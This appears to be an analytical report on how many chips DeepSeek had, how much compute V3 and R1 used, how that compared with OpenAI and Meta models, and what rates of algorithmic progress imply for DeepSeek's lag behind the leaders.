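| Chip | Number in the estimate | Peak 16-bit speed, trillion per second | Equivalent in H100s |
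|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 989 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 989 | 10,000 |
| H20 | about 30,000 | 148 | about 4,500 |
| Total | about 50,000 | | about 24,500 |

So the claim of 50,000 H100s implies twice the computing power of the estimate it resembles. It is also a more serious accusation, because Nvidia has needed a licence to ship H100s to China since August 2022. Even the 10,000 H100s that Patel and colleagues count raise the question of how DeepSeek got them, though "access" could include using chips in another country.

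The conversion suits pretraining, where arithmetic speed matters most. It undervalues the H20 for generating text, which depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Patel and colleagues note that the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster. Thirty thousand H20s would therefore add little to a pretraining cluster but a lot to RL or a chat service.

Spread over 50,000 chips, $1.6 billion is $32,000 per chip, close to the $30,000 that Interconnects gives as the market price of an H100. Patel and colleagues add $944 million for operating the clusters. If that covered only one year, running a chip would cost $2.16 an hour, more than the $2 at which DeepSeek assumes it could rent one, so the sum must cover several years. They are more confident in a lower figure, that DeepSeek has spent well above $500 million on hardware over its history. At $30,000 each, $500 million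 would buy about 17,000 chips.

Patel and colleagues give little public evidence for the count and refer readers to their Accelerator Model, a commercial data product, for detail. They do mention job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasts of tens of thousands of GPUs with no limits on use. Job advertisements are weak evidence of how many chips a company has, but a company with only 2,048 would risk being found out by the engineers it hired. Nvidia had made over a million H20s in nine months, so supply doesn't rule out the H20 part of the estimate. SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and benefits commercially from offering numbers that nobody else has, but it has no obvious stake in this one being high.

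The January 2025 version of the R1 paper didn't mention compute, and Patel and colleagues inferred that DeepSeek was hiding how many GPUs it had. That supporting argument failed when DeepSeek reported that September that R1-Zero and R1 had needed only 512 chips and 147,000 GPU hours. DeepSeek may still own far more chips than that, but reporting R1's training compute would not have revealed them.

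The best-documented purchase is older than all of these. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s, the generation before Hopper, in 2021, before any export rule prevented it. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a 暗涌Waves interview with Liang Wenfeng, who founded both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, supports this, describing a cluster of about 10,000 A100s that cost a billion yuan. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, also reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, and quotes a business partner who did not take his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster seriously. An A100 has about a third of an H100's arithmetic speed, so these chips add the equivalent of about 3,200 H100s, mostly useful for smaller experiments.

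### What officials, Nvidia and DeepSeek have disclosed

The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that US officials suspected DeepSeek of holding unauthorised H100s, but it gives no number of chips and no evidence. Officials who enforce export controls have reason to look for violations and, if they want tighter rules, to publicise them. The suspicion may still be right, but without a count it doesn't help in choosing between 10,000 chips and 50,000.

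Nvidia was more specific, saying it delivered the H800s used for R1 before US restrictions on them took effect, according to The Decoder. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, since an illegal shipment would expose it to penalties and endanger its remaining business in China. But the statement is consistent with the dates, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 until October 2023. It covers only the H800, so it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek obtained H100s from someone else.

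DeepSeek has an interest in looking both frugal and law-abiding. In its papers, it lists the chips used for each job: 2,048 H800s for V3, 512 for R1-Zero and R1, and an unstated number of A100s for the 30-billion-parameter prototype. It does not say that 2,048 is the size of its whole fleet.

DeepSeek's figures on serving users show that the fleet was larger. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recalls an analysis from February 2025 in which DeepSeek put an average day's income from R1's API at $562,027 and its profit margin at 545%. A margin above 100% has to mean profit as a share of cost, so the chips for that service can be worked out:

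- $562,027 ÷ 6.45 ≈ $87,000 of cost per day
- $87,000 ÷ $2 per GPU hour ≈ 43,600 GPU hours per day
- 43,600 ÷ 24 ≈ 1,800 chips running around the clock

A different hourly price would change the result in proportion. If 1,800 chips is about right, serving users took nearly as many chips as the 2,048 in V3's training cluster. If DeepSeek had only those 2,048, about 230 would have been left for research. It kept developing models, so it almost certainly had more, but this calculation gives no upper limit.

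### What share of a year's compute V3 and R1 used

The size of DeepSeek's fleet is uncertain, so the next table divides the 2,935,000 GPU hours for V3 and R1 by the hours that fleets of different sizes can supply in a year.

| Chips | GPU hours in a year | Share used by V3 and R1 | Time for both if every chip worked on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 17.9 million | 16% | 60 days |
| 10,000 | 87.6 million | 3.4% | 12 days |
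| 20,000 | 175 million | 1.7% | 6 days |
| 50,000 | 438 million | 0.7% | 2.4 days |

The last row counts every chip as an H800. If the H20s are weighted by their arithmetic speed, the fleet of 50,000 is equivalent to 24,500 H800s and the share rises to 1.4%. The shares also assume that the chips run every hour of the year, which no fleet does. If repairs and gaps between jobs take up a fifth of the time, each share rises by a quarter, so 3.4% becomes 4.2%.

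All four rows are compatible with the hours that DeepSeek published. Even if DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, V3 could still have taken only 2.8 million GPU hours. The size of the fleet determines how much other work DeepSeek could have done besides the final runs. A fleet of 2,048 chips leaves 15 million GPU hours for that work, about five for each hour of the final runs, while 50,000 chips leave 435 million, or almost 150 for each.

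Some of those hours went to serving customers. A service running on 1,800 chips uses about 16 million GPU hours in a year, more than five times the number used to train V3 and R1. R1 became popular only after its release, though, so DeepSeek presumably had more of its chips free for research in 2024.

### How much R&D compute the two models probably needed

Another approach starts from the cost of the final runs and estimates how much other R&D compute usually goes with them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, compared three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, roughly $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. The other two, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their compute spending when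 they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax reported $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, each for one year.

Neither company disclosed what its final runs cost, so Denain and Wu converted the FLOP of each released model into GPU hours and multiplied them by a rental price. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining, and drew 50,000 random combinations to see how much the result could vary. Companies pay for a model's compute some months before releasing it, so the study matched each year of spending to models released one quarter later. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

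If DeepSeek had spent its compute in the same proportions, its 2,935,000 hours of final runs would imply these totals:

| Share taken from | Final runs as a share of R&D compute | Implied R&D GPU hours | Chips needed for a year | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 13.0 million | about 1,500 | $26 million |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 23.9 million | about 2,700 | $48 million |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 30.6 million | about 3,500 | $61 million |

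V3's cluster of 2,048 chips lies inside this range, so DeepSeek could have developed both models with between one and nearly two clusters of that size. It did not need 50,000 chips to do so, but this does not show whether it had them.

The inference is loose. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding that model family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%. Denain and Wu regard this estimate as a lower bound because they could not also remove Hailuo's research costs. A share of 6.4% for DeepSeek would mean 5,200 chips. Z.ai's reported spending covers mainly fees to outside providers and excludes its own hardware, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. The cost of RL is also uncertain. The study's main text assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for RL, while its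 appendix uses 1% to 10%. R1-Zero ran at 1.7% to 4.4%, which only the appendix's range covers.

DeepSeek's numerator is also incomplete. The three companies' shares include every model they released in a year, but the 2,935,000 hours cover only V3, R1-Zero and R1. V2 came out seven months before V3, so a year of R&D ending with R1 would include at least part of the work on V2. Each additional million hours of final runs raises the estimate by 500 to 1,200 chips.

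It is also unclear which company DeepSeek resembles. Denain and Wu suggest that a follower should need fewer experiments, because it can read what the leaders published, train on their outputs, or simply know that something is possible. A higher share would then go to final runs. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and they consider three companies too few to settle it. R1 looks like a follower's project, since OpenAI had already shown that long reasoning worked, but V3 does not. According to Patel and colleagues, V3's attention mechanism alone took several months of a team's time and GPU hours. OpenAI's share is therefore probably a better guide to V3 than MiniMax's, which points to the upper end of the range.

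### How $6 million and $1.6 billion can both be right

The estimate of $1.6 billion for servers is about 270 times the $5.87 million for V3 and R1. Two differences in what the figures measure account for the whole gap:

- The final runs used the equivalent of 335 chips for a year, and the estimate covers 50,000 chips. That is a factor of 149.
- A year's rent at $2 an hour comes to $17,520 per chip, and the estimate allows $32,000 to buy one with its share of a server. That is a factor of 1.8.

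Multiplied together, they give 273, which leaves no unexplained remainder that DeepSeek could have hidden in its account of the final runs. As Patel and colleagues say, $6 million could not have built the company that trained V3, but it is about what the run would cost to rent, as DeepSeek says.

Estimates between the two figures usually include more than the final run but less than all the compute DeepSeek held. The Decoder notes that outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. The R&D calculation above gives $26 million to $61 million, at the low end of that range, while buying 10,000 chips at $30,000 each costs $300 million, at the high end. Readers can't tell whether two estimates disagree unless they know whether each one includes experiments or hardware purchases.

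### Whether DeepSeek was short of chips

According to a leaked transcript, if it is genuine, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had no compute to spare, even if V3 and R1 took only a few per cent of a year's hours. The transcript is of a four-hour meeting on 20 May 2026 and began to circulate in July. Feng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published the text as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), warning that speech-recognition software had produced it, an AI had tidied it up, and names and numbers could be wrong.

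The gist of the transcript is still probably authentic. Fortune (2026), in a Bloomberg story, reported that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks to investors. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cited two people on what Liang had told investors about Huawei, and their account overlaps with the transcript. Individual numbers deserve caution, however. Saleem (2026), in *DeepSeek CEO Believes NVIDIA Is Now "Digging Its Own Grave"*, reports Liang as saying that DeepSeek's compute allows only models with around 10 billion active parameters. But V3 had 37 billion, and DeepSeek had previewed a model with 49 billion a month before the meeting.

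In the transcript published by Jiemian News, *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (界面新闻, 2026), Liang says that DeepSeek believes in making models larger and that only a lack of compute stops it. He adds that Chinese companies are still far from the end of scaling that people in Silicon Valley talk about. He also attributes the gap in talent to compute, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that he puts China six to 18 months behind the US, mainly because it lacks compute.

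Liang was speaking to potential investors, and a shortage that money could fix is a good argument for investing, but he also gave a concrete estimate. According to Saleem, Liang said that training a model as big as the largest ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting research. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100, so 200,000 of them equal about 100,000 H100s, nearly 50 times the size of V3's cluster.

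A company can therefore have idle hours over a year and still be short of chips for the run it wants. V3's final run had to fit on one cluster with a fast network, and DeepSeek could not add chips in another city or A100s from 2021 without slowing the whole run. Dividing the run's hours by the whole fleet's hours hides this limit. The 3.4% figure for 10,000 chips would mean DeepSeek had compute to spare only if it could have joined all 10,000 together and had no experiments waiting.

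Liang describes only some of DeepSeek's work as short of compute. In a Q&A that the newsletter publisher Momentum Works translated, he says exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. For post-training, he names high-quality labelled data as the main gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, and says expanding it takes time more than money or chips. But in the same session he says DeepSeek can't afford as much labelling as US companies, so money must play some part. About half of the company's core researchers were labelling data. The chip shortage thus seems to have limited mainly the size of DeepSeek's models and the number of large experiments, while other shortages limited post-training.

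Chips are worth more to DeepSeek if they can earn money by serving users. Liang says that DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover the price of its equipment in ten months. A $30,000 chip would then have to bring in about $4.10 an hour, twice the rent DeepSeek assumes in its papers. At that rate, the chip hours used for V3 and R1 would be worth $12 million instead of $5.87 million. This is only an illustration, because the prices date from 2026 and the runs from 2024 and 2025. But for a company that can't easily buy more chips, the income it gives up by using them for training is a more realistic cost than the rent.

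### Holdings and orders in 2026

The transcript also contains the only total for DeepSeek's fleet attributed to the company's founder, the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s. Most of these had arrived in the previous month or two, according to Saleem, so DeepSeek would have had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026.

This is hard to reconcile with the estimate from January 2025. Patel and colleagues counted 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which is 20,000 chips before any H20s. Part of the difference could be chips that High-Flyer used, or rented chips that DeepSeek no longer had in 2026. Liang may also have left out older chips, or the software may have transcribed him incorrectly. But if his statement is accurate, 50,000 chips is a poor estimate of the compute available for developing V3 and R1, and the 10,000-chip row in the table above is closer. The final runs would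 then have used at least 3.4% of a year's chip-hours. That is still well below the shares at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, which would be expected if some of the chips were used for trading or serving users.

DeepSeek now has far more money than in 2025. In June 2026 it closed its first outside funding round, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including about 20 billion yuan from Liang, according to 界面新闻. At $32,000 per chip, $7.4 billion would pay for about 230,000 H100s, more than ten times the fleet Liang described. Export rules prevent DeepSeek from placing such an order with Nvidia, and Huawei can't yet make up the shortfall.

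ChinaTalk reports from the leaked minutes that Huawei has allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger Chinese internet companies. They equal about 8,000 H100s by Epoch AI's rating. They were probably not among the 20,000 H100 equivalents in May, because The Information reports that Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest. Adding them would bring DeepSeek to about 28,000 H100 equivalents, a little over a quarter of what Liang says the largest models need for training. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, with high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck.

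Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek's allocation of Huawei chips was smaller because the internet companies needed them more, while DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", in ChinaTalk's translation. The remark includes no number or supplier, and it comes from an unconfirmed document. But the admission was against DeepSeek's interest, which makes it better evidence of irregular supply than US officials' earlier suspicions. It also means that a count of legal sales would miss some of DeepSeek's chips.

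The most recent reporting still describes a shortage of compute. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, an interview from early December 2026, Leong (2026) spoke to the Asia bureau chief of The Information about why DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot have more money than compute to spend it on. One way around the controls had been to use Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, but a new US rule on remote access is closing that route. Chips used this way would add to the compute a company can access without adding to the chips it owns.

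## Choosing a comparison and computing the ratio

DeepSeek's final-run compute is well documented, but calculating a ratio also requires the leading model's compute. Meta published the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, but few people regarded it as the leading model. OpenAI published no comparable figure for GPT-4o or o1, the models that V3 and R1 caught up with.

### Ratios against Meta and OpenAI

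Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that pretraining Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule of six gives the same figure for Llama and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, so Llama took about 11.5 times as much compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) instead compares Llama's 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s with V3's 2.788 million on H800s, a ratio of 11.

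The two ratios agree because both runs achieved about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, counting only operations that involve the parameters. V3's advantage over Llama therefore came almost entirely from needing fewer operations. Llama uses 10.9 times as many parameters for each token and was trained on 5% more tokens. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and scheduling let V3, which is harder to run efficiently, match the per-chip speed of Meta's simpler model.

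Comparing V3 with Llama may overstate how efficient V3 was. If Alibaba trained the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on all 18 trillion tokens of that family's data, it took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of Llama's total. Epoch AI gives Qwen and Llama nearly the same score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. By that estimate, Qwen took only 2.4 times as much compute as V3. Much of the elevenfold ratio between Llama and V3 therefore reflects how much compute Meta used to reach that level, and other developers had reached it with less before V3 came out.

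Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, against 4 × 10^24 for R1. The estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the training that followed, so it is effectively a figure for GPT-4o, and the two models have the same ratio to R1 by assumption. If OpenAI's RL had used as much compute as the pretraining, the ratio for o1 would be 20 instead of 10.

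The last three rows below compare R&D compute, using the estimate of $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024 and DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

| Leader | DeepSeek | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 30.84 million GPU hours | V3, 2.79 million | 11 | Both published by the developers |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | 11.5 | Both calculated from published figures |
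| GPT-4o or o1, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | R1, 4 × 10^24 | 10 | Leader guessed, DeepSeek calculated |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, $5 billion | 50,000 chips of mixed types for a year, $430 million | 12 | Both estimated |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, $5 billion | 10,000 H800s for a year, $175 million | 29 | Both estimated |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, $5 billion | R&D implied by V3 and R1, $26 million to $61 million | 80 to 190 | Both estimated |

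The R&D ratio ranges from 12 to 190, depending on how much compute DeepSeek had and how much of it went to research. The $61 million figure is also partly circular, since it assumes that DeepSeek divided its compute between final runs and experiments as OpenAI did. The final-run ratio of about ten is much more certain, although only Meta's figure is published. It is also the right ratio for predicting a lag, because estimates of algorithmic progress cover only the compute needed to train a model, not the experiments behind it.

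### R1 against o1, benchmark by benchmark

A ratio of ten means little unless the models are about equally capable. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for both R1 and the December 2024 version of o1 on ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 65.9% | 63.4% |
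| Codeforces | Programming contests | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice academic knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| DROP | Reasoning about a passage | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

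R1 and o1 each lead on five of the ten benchmarks. Epoch AI counted six wins out of 11 for o1, but DeepSeek's table lists Codeforces twice, once as a rating and once as a percentile.

The margins between R1 and o1 are uneven, which a count of wins doesn't show. R1's five leads are all 2.5 points or less, while o1 leads by 4 points on GPQA Diamond, 8 on Aider-Polyglot and 17 on SimpleQA. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, but not in recalling facts.

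R1's weakness on facts predates its reasoning training. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, also scores well above R1 on SimpleQA, at 38.2%. V3's smaller pretraining run may explain part of the gap, but the languages in the training data evidently matter too, since V3 scores 68.0% on a Chinese version of the test and GPT-4o scores 58.7%. The SimpleQA gap is therefore not a reliable measure of the difference in pretraining compute.

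DeepSeek chose the benchmarks, and developers tend to publish results that suit them, so Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall than the table suggests. DeepSeek also took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China. The two companies may have used different prompts or settings, so a half-point difference is not evidence that either model is better.

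R1 also scored close to o1 on newer mathematics questions. On a 15-question AIME paper from 2025, released after R1's training, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers and o1 averaged 12.0. V3's advantage over GPT-4o looks less certain. V3 scored 39.2% to GPT-4o's 9.3% on AIME 2024, but averaged only 3.3 correct answers to GPT-4o's 2.0 on the 2025 paper. The smaller gap could be due to chance, given only 15 questions, or V3 could have seen some of the 2024 problems in training.

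V3 and GPT-4o are otherwise well matched, though V3 scores higher on most of the 20 benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison. GPT-4o scores higher only on SimpleQA and FRAMES, which tests question answering over long documents.

### Independent evaluations

Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the ranking adjusted for writing style. DeepSeek chose to report this result but had no control over the votes. But votes measure what users like, and many everyday questions are too easy to show a difference between two strong models.

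Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is more useful here because it puts all the models on one scale:

| Model | Release date | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6 to 135.6 |
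| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 |

On the index, R1 is a little over halfway from o1-preview to o1. Its interval falls just short of o1's, which supports the suspicion that DeepSeek's table made R1 look slightly better than it was. R1 trails o1 by three points, which was two or three months of progress at the time, since the best reasoning models were improving by about 14 points a year.

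V3 scores four points above both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, although the intervals overlap, so a ratio of 10 or 11 against those models probably understates how efficiently DeepSeek used its compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which scores 134.3, is a closer match for V3, but we can't compute a ratio against it because Anthropic hasn't published its training compute.

### How far behind DeepSeek was

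The lag also depends on which models count as equal:

| Leader's model | DeepSeek's model | Lag in months | DeepSeek's score minus the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | V3 | 7.5 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | V3 | 5.1 | +4.1 |
| o1-preview | R1 | 4.3 | +3.9 |
| o1 | R1 | 1.1 | −3.0 |
| o1 | R1, updated version of 28 May 2025 | 5.3 | −0.7 |
| o1 | V3.2-Exp, 29 September 2025 | 9.4 | +2.3 |

The one-month gap between o1 and R1 understates DeepSeek's lag, because R1 hadn't quite reached o1's level. DeepSeek's May 2025 update came within a point of o1. The first DeepSeek model in the index to score clearly higher than o1 was V3.2-Exp, an experimental version of V3.2. A fair estimate of the lag behind o1 is five to nine months. R1 was about four months behind o1-preview.

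These lags are consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Release dates are only a rough guide to when a company had a working model. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI had finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lag longer. DeepSeek also had an R1-type model in use before V3's release in December, which would make it shorter. A few weeks either way would change the lag behind o1-preview noticeably, but it would still be less than a year.

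### The lag that a tenfold ratio predicts

Each year, better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could simply wait until the requirement had fallen by a factor of ten:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly improvement)

If efficiency improves threefold each year, matching the leader's result takes a third of the original compute after one year, a ninth after two, and a tenth after about 2.1. The compute needed falls to a tenth after 1.7 years if efficiency improves fourfold each year, and after one year if it improves tenfold.

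The formula assumes that the follower's compute stays constant and that it gains from new methods at the average rate. If its compute were growing, a gap measured on the day of the leader's release would close sooner. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold improvement in algorithms, that would cut the wait from 2.1 years to ten months. But this doesn't explain DeepSeek's short lag, because the ratio of ten already includes any growth in DeepSeek's compute before it trained V3.

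#### Where the rates come from

The three rates measure different things, and none has a narrow margin of error.

The figure of **three times a year** comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives their exact result as a halving of the required compute every eight months, or 2.83 times a year. This is the compute needed to predict the next token equally well, so the figure leaves out RL and other post-training, a serious omission for R1. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), which explains what the figure measures, guesses 4.5 times a year once performance on actual tasks counts.

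*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress is "maybe ~4x/year". Amodei can see Anthropic's internal results, but outsiders can't check the number.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of **ten times a year**, counting all training compute, including post-training. The author gives an 80% interval of two to 50 and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One of the estimates behind that guess, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is about six times a year, with results from one to 50 depending on the model family.

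The central estimates all predict a longer lag than DeepSeek's, but the intervals are so wide that a short lag isn't necessarily an anomaly, and progress may simply have been fast. The predicted lag is more than three years at two times a year but only seven months at 50 times a year, which is about V3's actual lag behind GPT-4o.

A follower may also progress more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured improvement may come from a few methods that save more compute as training runs grow. According to Epoch AI's summary of its experiments, a modern Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A follower whose compute didn't increase would miss that growth in efficiency. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach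 estimates progress at only 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed, which would make the wait nearly five years. But these experiments used runs millions of times smaller than V3's, so I give them less weight than estimates from large models.

#### Catching up is faster than leading

An average rate may also miss the advantages of following, such as access to the leader's published methods and outputs. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tries to measure this directly. It tracks the least compute that had reached each capability level between 2023 and 2025, and finds that this minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. At those rates, a follower would need seven to ten months to match the leader with a tenth of the compute, which is close to what DeepSeek achieved.

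The estimate is fragile, though. Rates for individual capability levels ranged from two to about 30,000 times a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that inefficient models such as Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were driving the result. The author removed both and still got 16 to 44 times a year. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the estimate was too high. The data also leave out o1 and other models with no reliable compute figure, so they are little help in judging how quickly anyone caught up with OpenAI.

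A catch-up rate doesn't explain much by itself, either, because it combines the effects of distillation, copied methods and reasoning training. The data behind it also include DeepSeek's efficient models, so using it to predict DeepSeek's lag would be partly circular.

#### What remains of the tenfold ratio

If progress cuts the required compute threefold each year, 7.5 months of progress halves it. V3's lag therefore accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold compute ratio and leaves a factor of five. The table shows this calculation for the other rates and models. The ratio is ten throughout because V3.2-Exp's estimated compute, 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, is close to R1's.

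| Comparison | Lag in months | Left at 3 times a year | Left at 4 times | Left at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 after GPT-4o | 7.5 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| R1 after o1-preview | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| V3.2-Exp after o1 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The guess for OpenAI's compute affects every row. If GPT-4o and o1 took only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, all the remaining factors would be half as large, and V3's would be close to 1 if progress is assumed to be ten times a year. On the central figures, DeepSeek would have needed roughly two to seven times as much compute if it had made only average progress.

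## Separating stage allocation from other savings

DeepSeek came close to two OpenAI models with about a tenth of the compute. V3 reached GPT-4o's level mainly through pretraining, so stage allocation, the way a developer divides its compute between pretraining, RL and distillation, explains little of its result. R1 then came near o1 after DeepSeek added 147,000 GPU hours of RL and fine-tuning, 5% of the combined total for V3 and R1. Stage allocation explains most of that result, but OpenAI had already taken the same approach with o1.

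### How V3 came near GPT-4o

RL's small share of GPU hours may not reflect how much it contributed to V3, since R1 later gained a great deal from a small share. The scores of V3's base model, which had no RL or other post-training, are better evidence. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the base model was about level with GPT-4o on the multiple-choice test MMLU (87.1% to 87.2%) and ahead of it on the reading test DROP (89.0% to 83.7%).

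Post-training raised scores more on harder questions. On MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU, the base model scores 64.4% and the finished V3 scores 75.9%, above GPT-4o's 72.6%. In competition mathematics, V3 learned from the answers of an R1-type model, so it benefited indirectly from some RL compute, but that contribution was narrow.

The other candidates are V3's architecture, its data, its later date and any outputs it received from other companies' models. For architecture, Sanderson and colleagues use a measure called compute-equivalent gain:

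gain = compute of the baseline model / compute of an equally good, more efficient model

They put V3's gain over Llama 3.1 405B at about 11-fold. That is only the ratio of GPU hours, and they acknowledge that differences in chips and other improvements confound it. They consider another figure more reliable: the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, trained about seven times as fast as a conventional model using the same number of operations per token. An earlier DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model matched a conventional Llama 2 model with 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold gain. The mixture-of-experts design alone could therefore account for much of V3's advantage over Llama 3.1, which doesn't use it. It may account for less of V3's advantage over GPT-4o, whose architecture OpenAI hasn't published.

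Average progress over the 7.5 months between GPT-4o and V3 amounts to a factor of two to four, depending on the rate. Multiplying this by the gain from architecture would count some gains twice, because average progress consists largely of architectural changes like these spreading between developers.

The effects of V3's pretraining data, and of the text from other models within it, are harder to measure. DeepSeek writes that the data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and says this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages in the data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has published no experiment that removes either kind of text, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

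#### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, argues that V3 needs no special explanation. Its training cost, he writes, is "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He calculates it like this:

1. The cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year.
2. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have been three to four times cheaper.
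3. V3 is worse than Sonnet and GPT-4o, by a factor of about two in compute.
4. A model like V3 could therefore cost about eight times less than the American models and still be on trend.

Amodei puts Sonnet's training cost at "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 8.9 times as much as V3's $5.6 million, and V3's cost is roughly what he expects.

The third step is the weakest. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, V3 scores 4.3 points above GPT-4o and only 1.2 below the October 2024 version of Sonnet. DeepSeek's own tests partly support Amodei's remark that Sonnet is much better at real-world coding. Sonnet fixes 50.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, against 42.0% for V3, but V3 leads by 49.6% to 45.3% on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test. Without the factor of two, the trend implies a model three to four times cheaper. That leaves a factor of one to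 three to explain for Sonnet, and about three for GPT-4o if its guessed compute ratio of ten is right.

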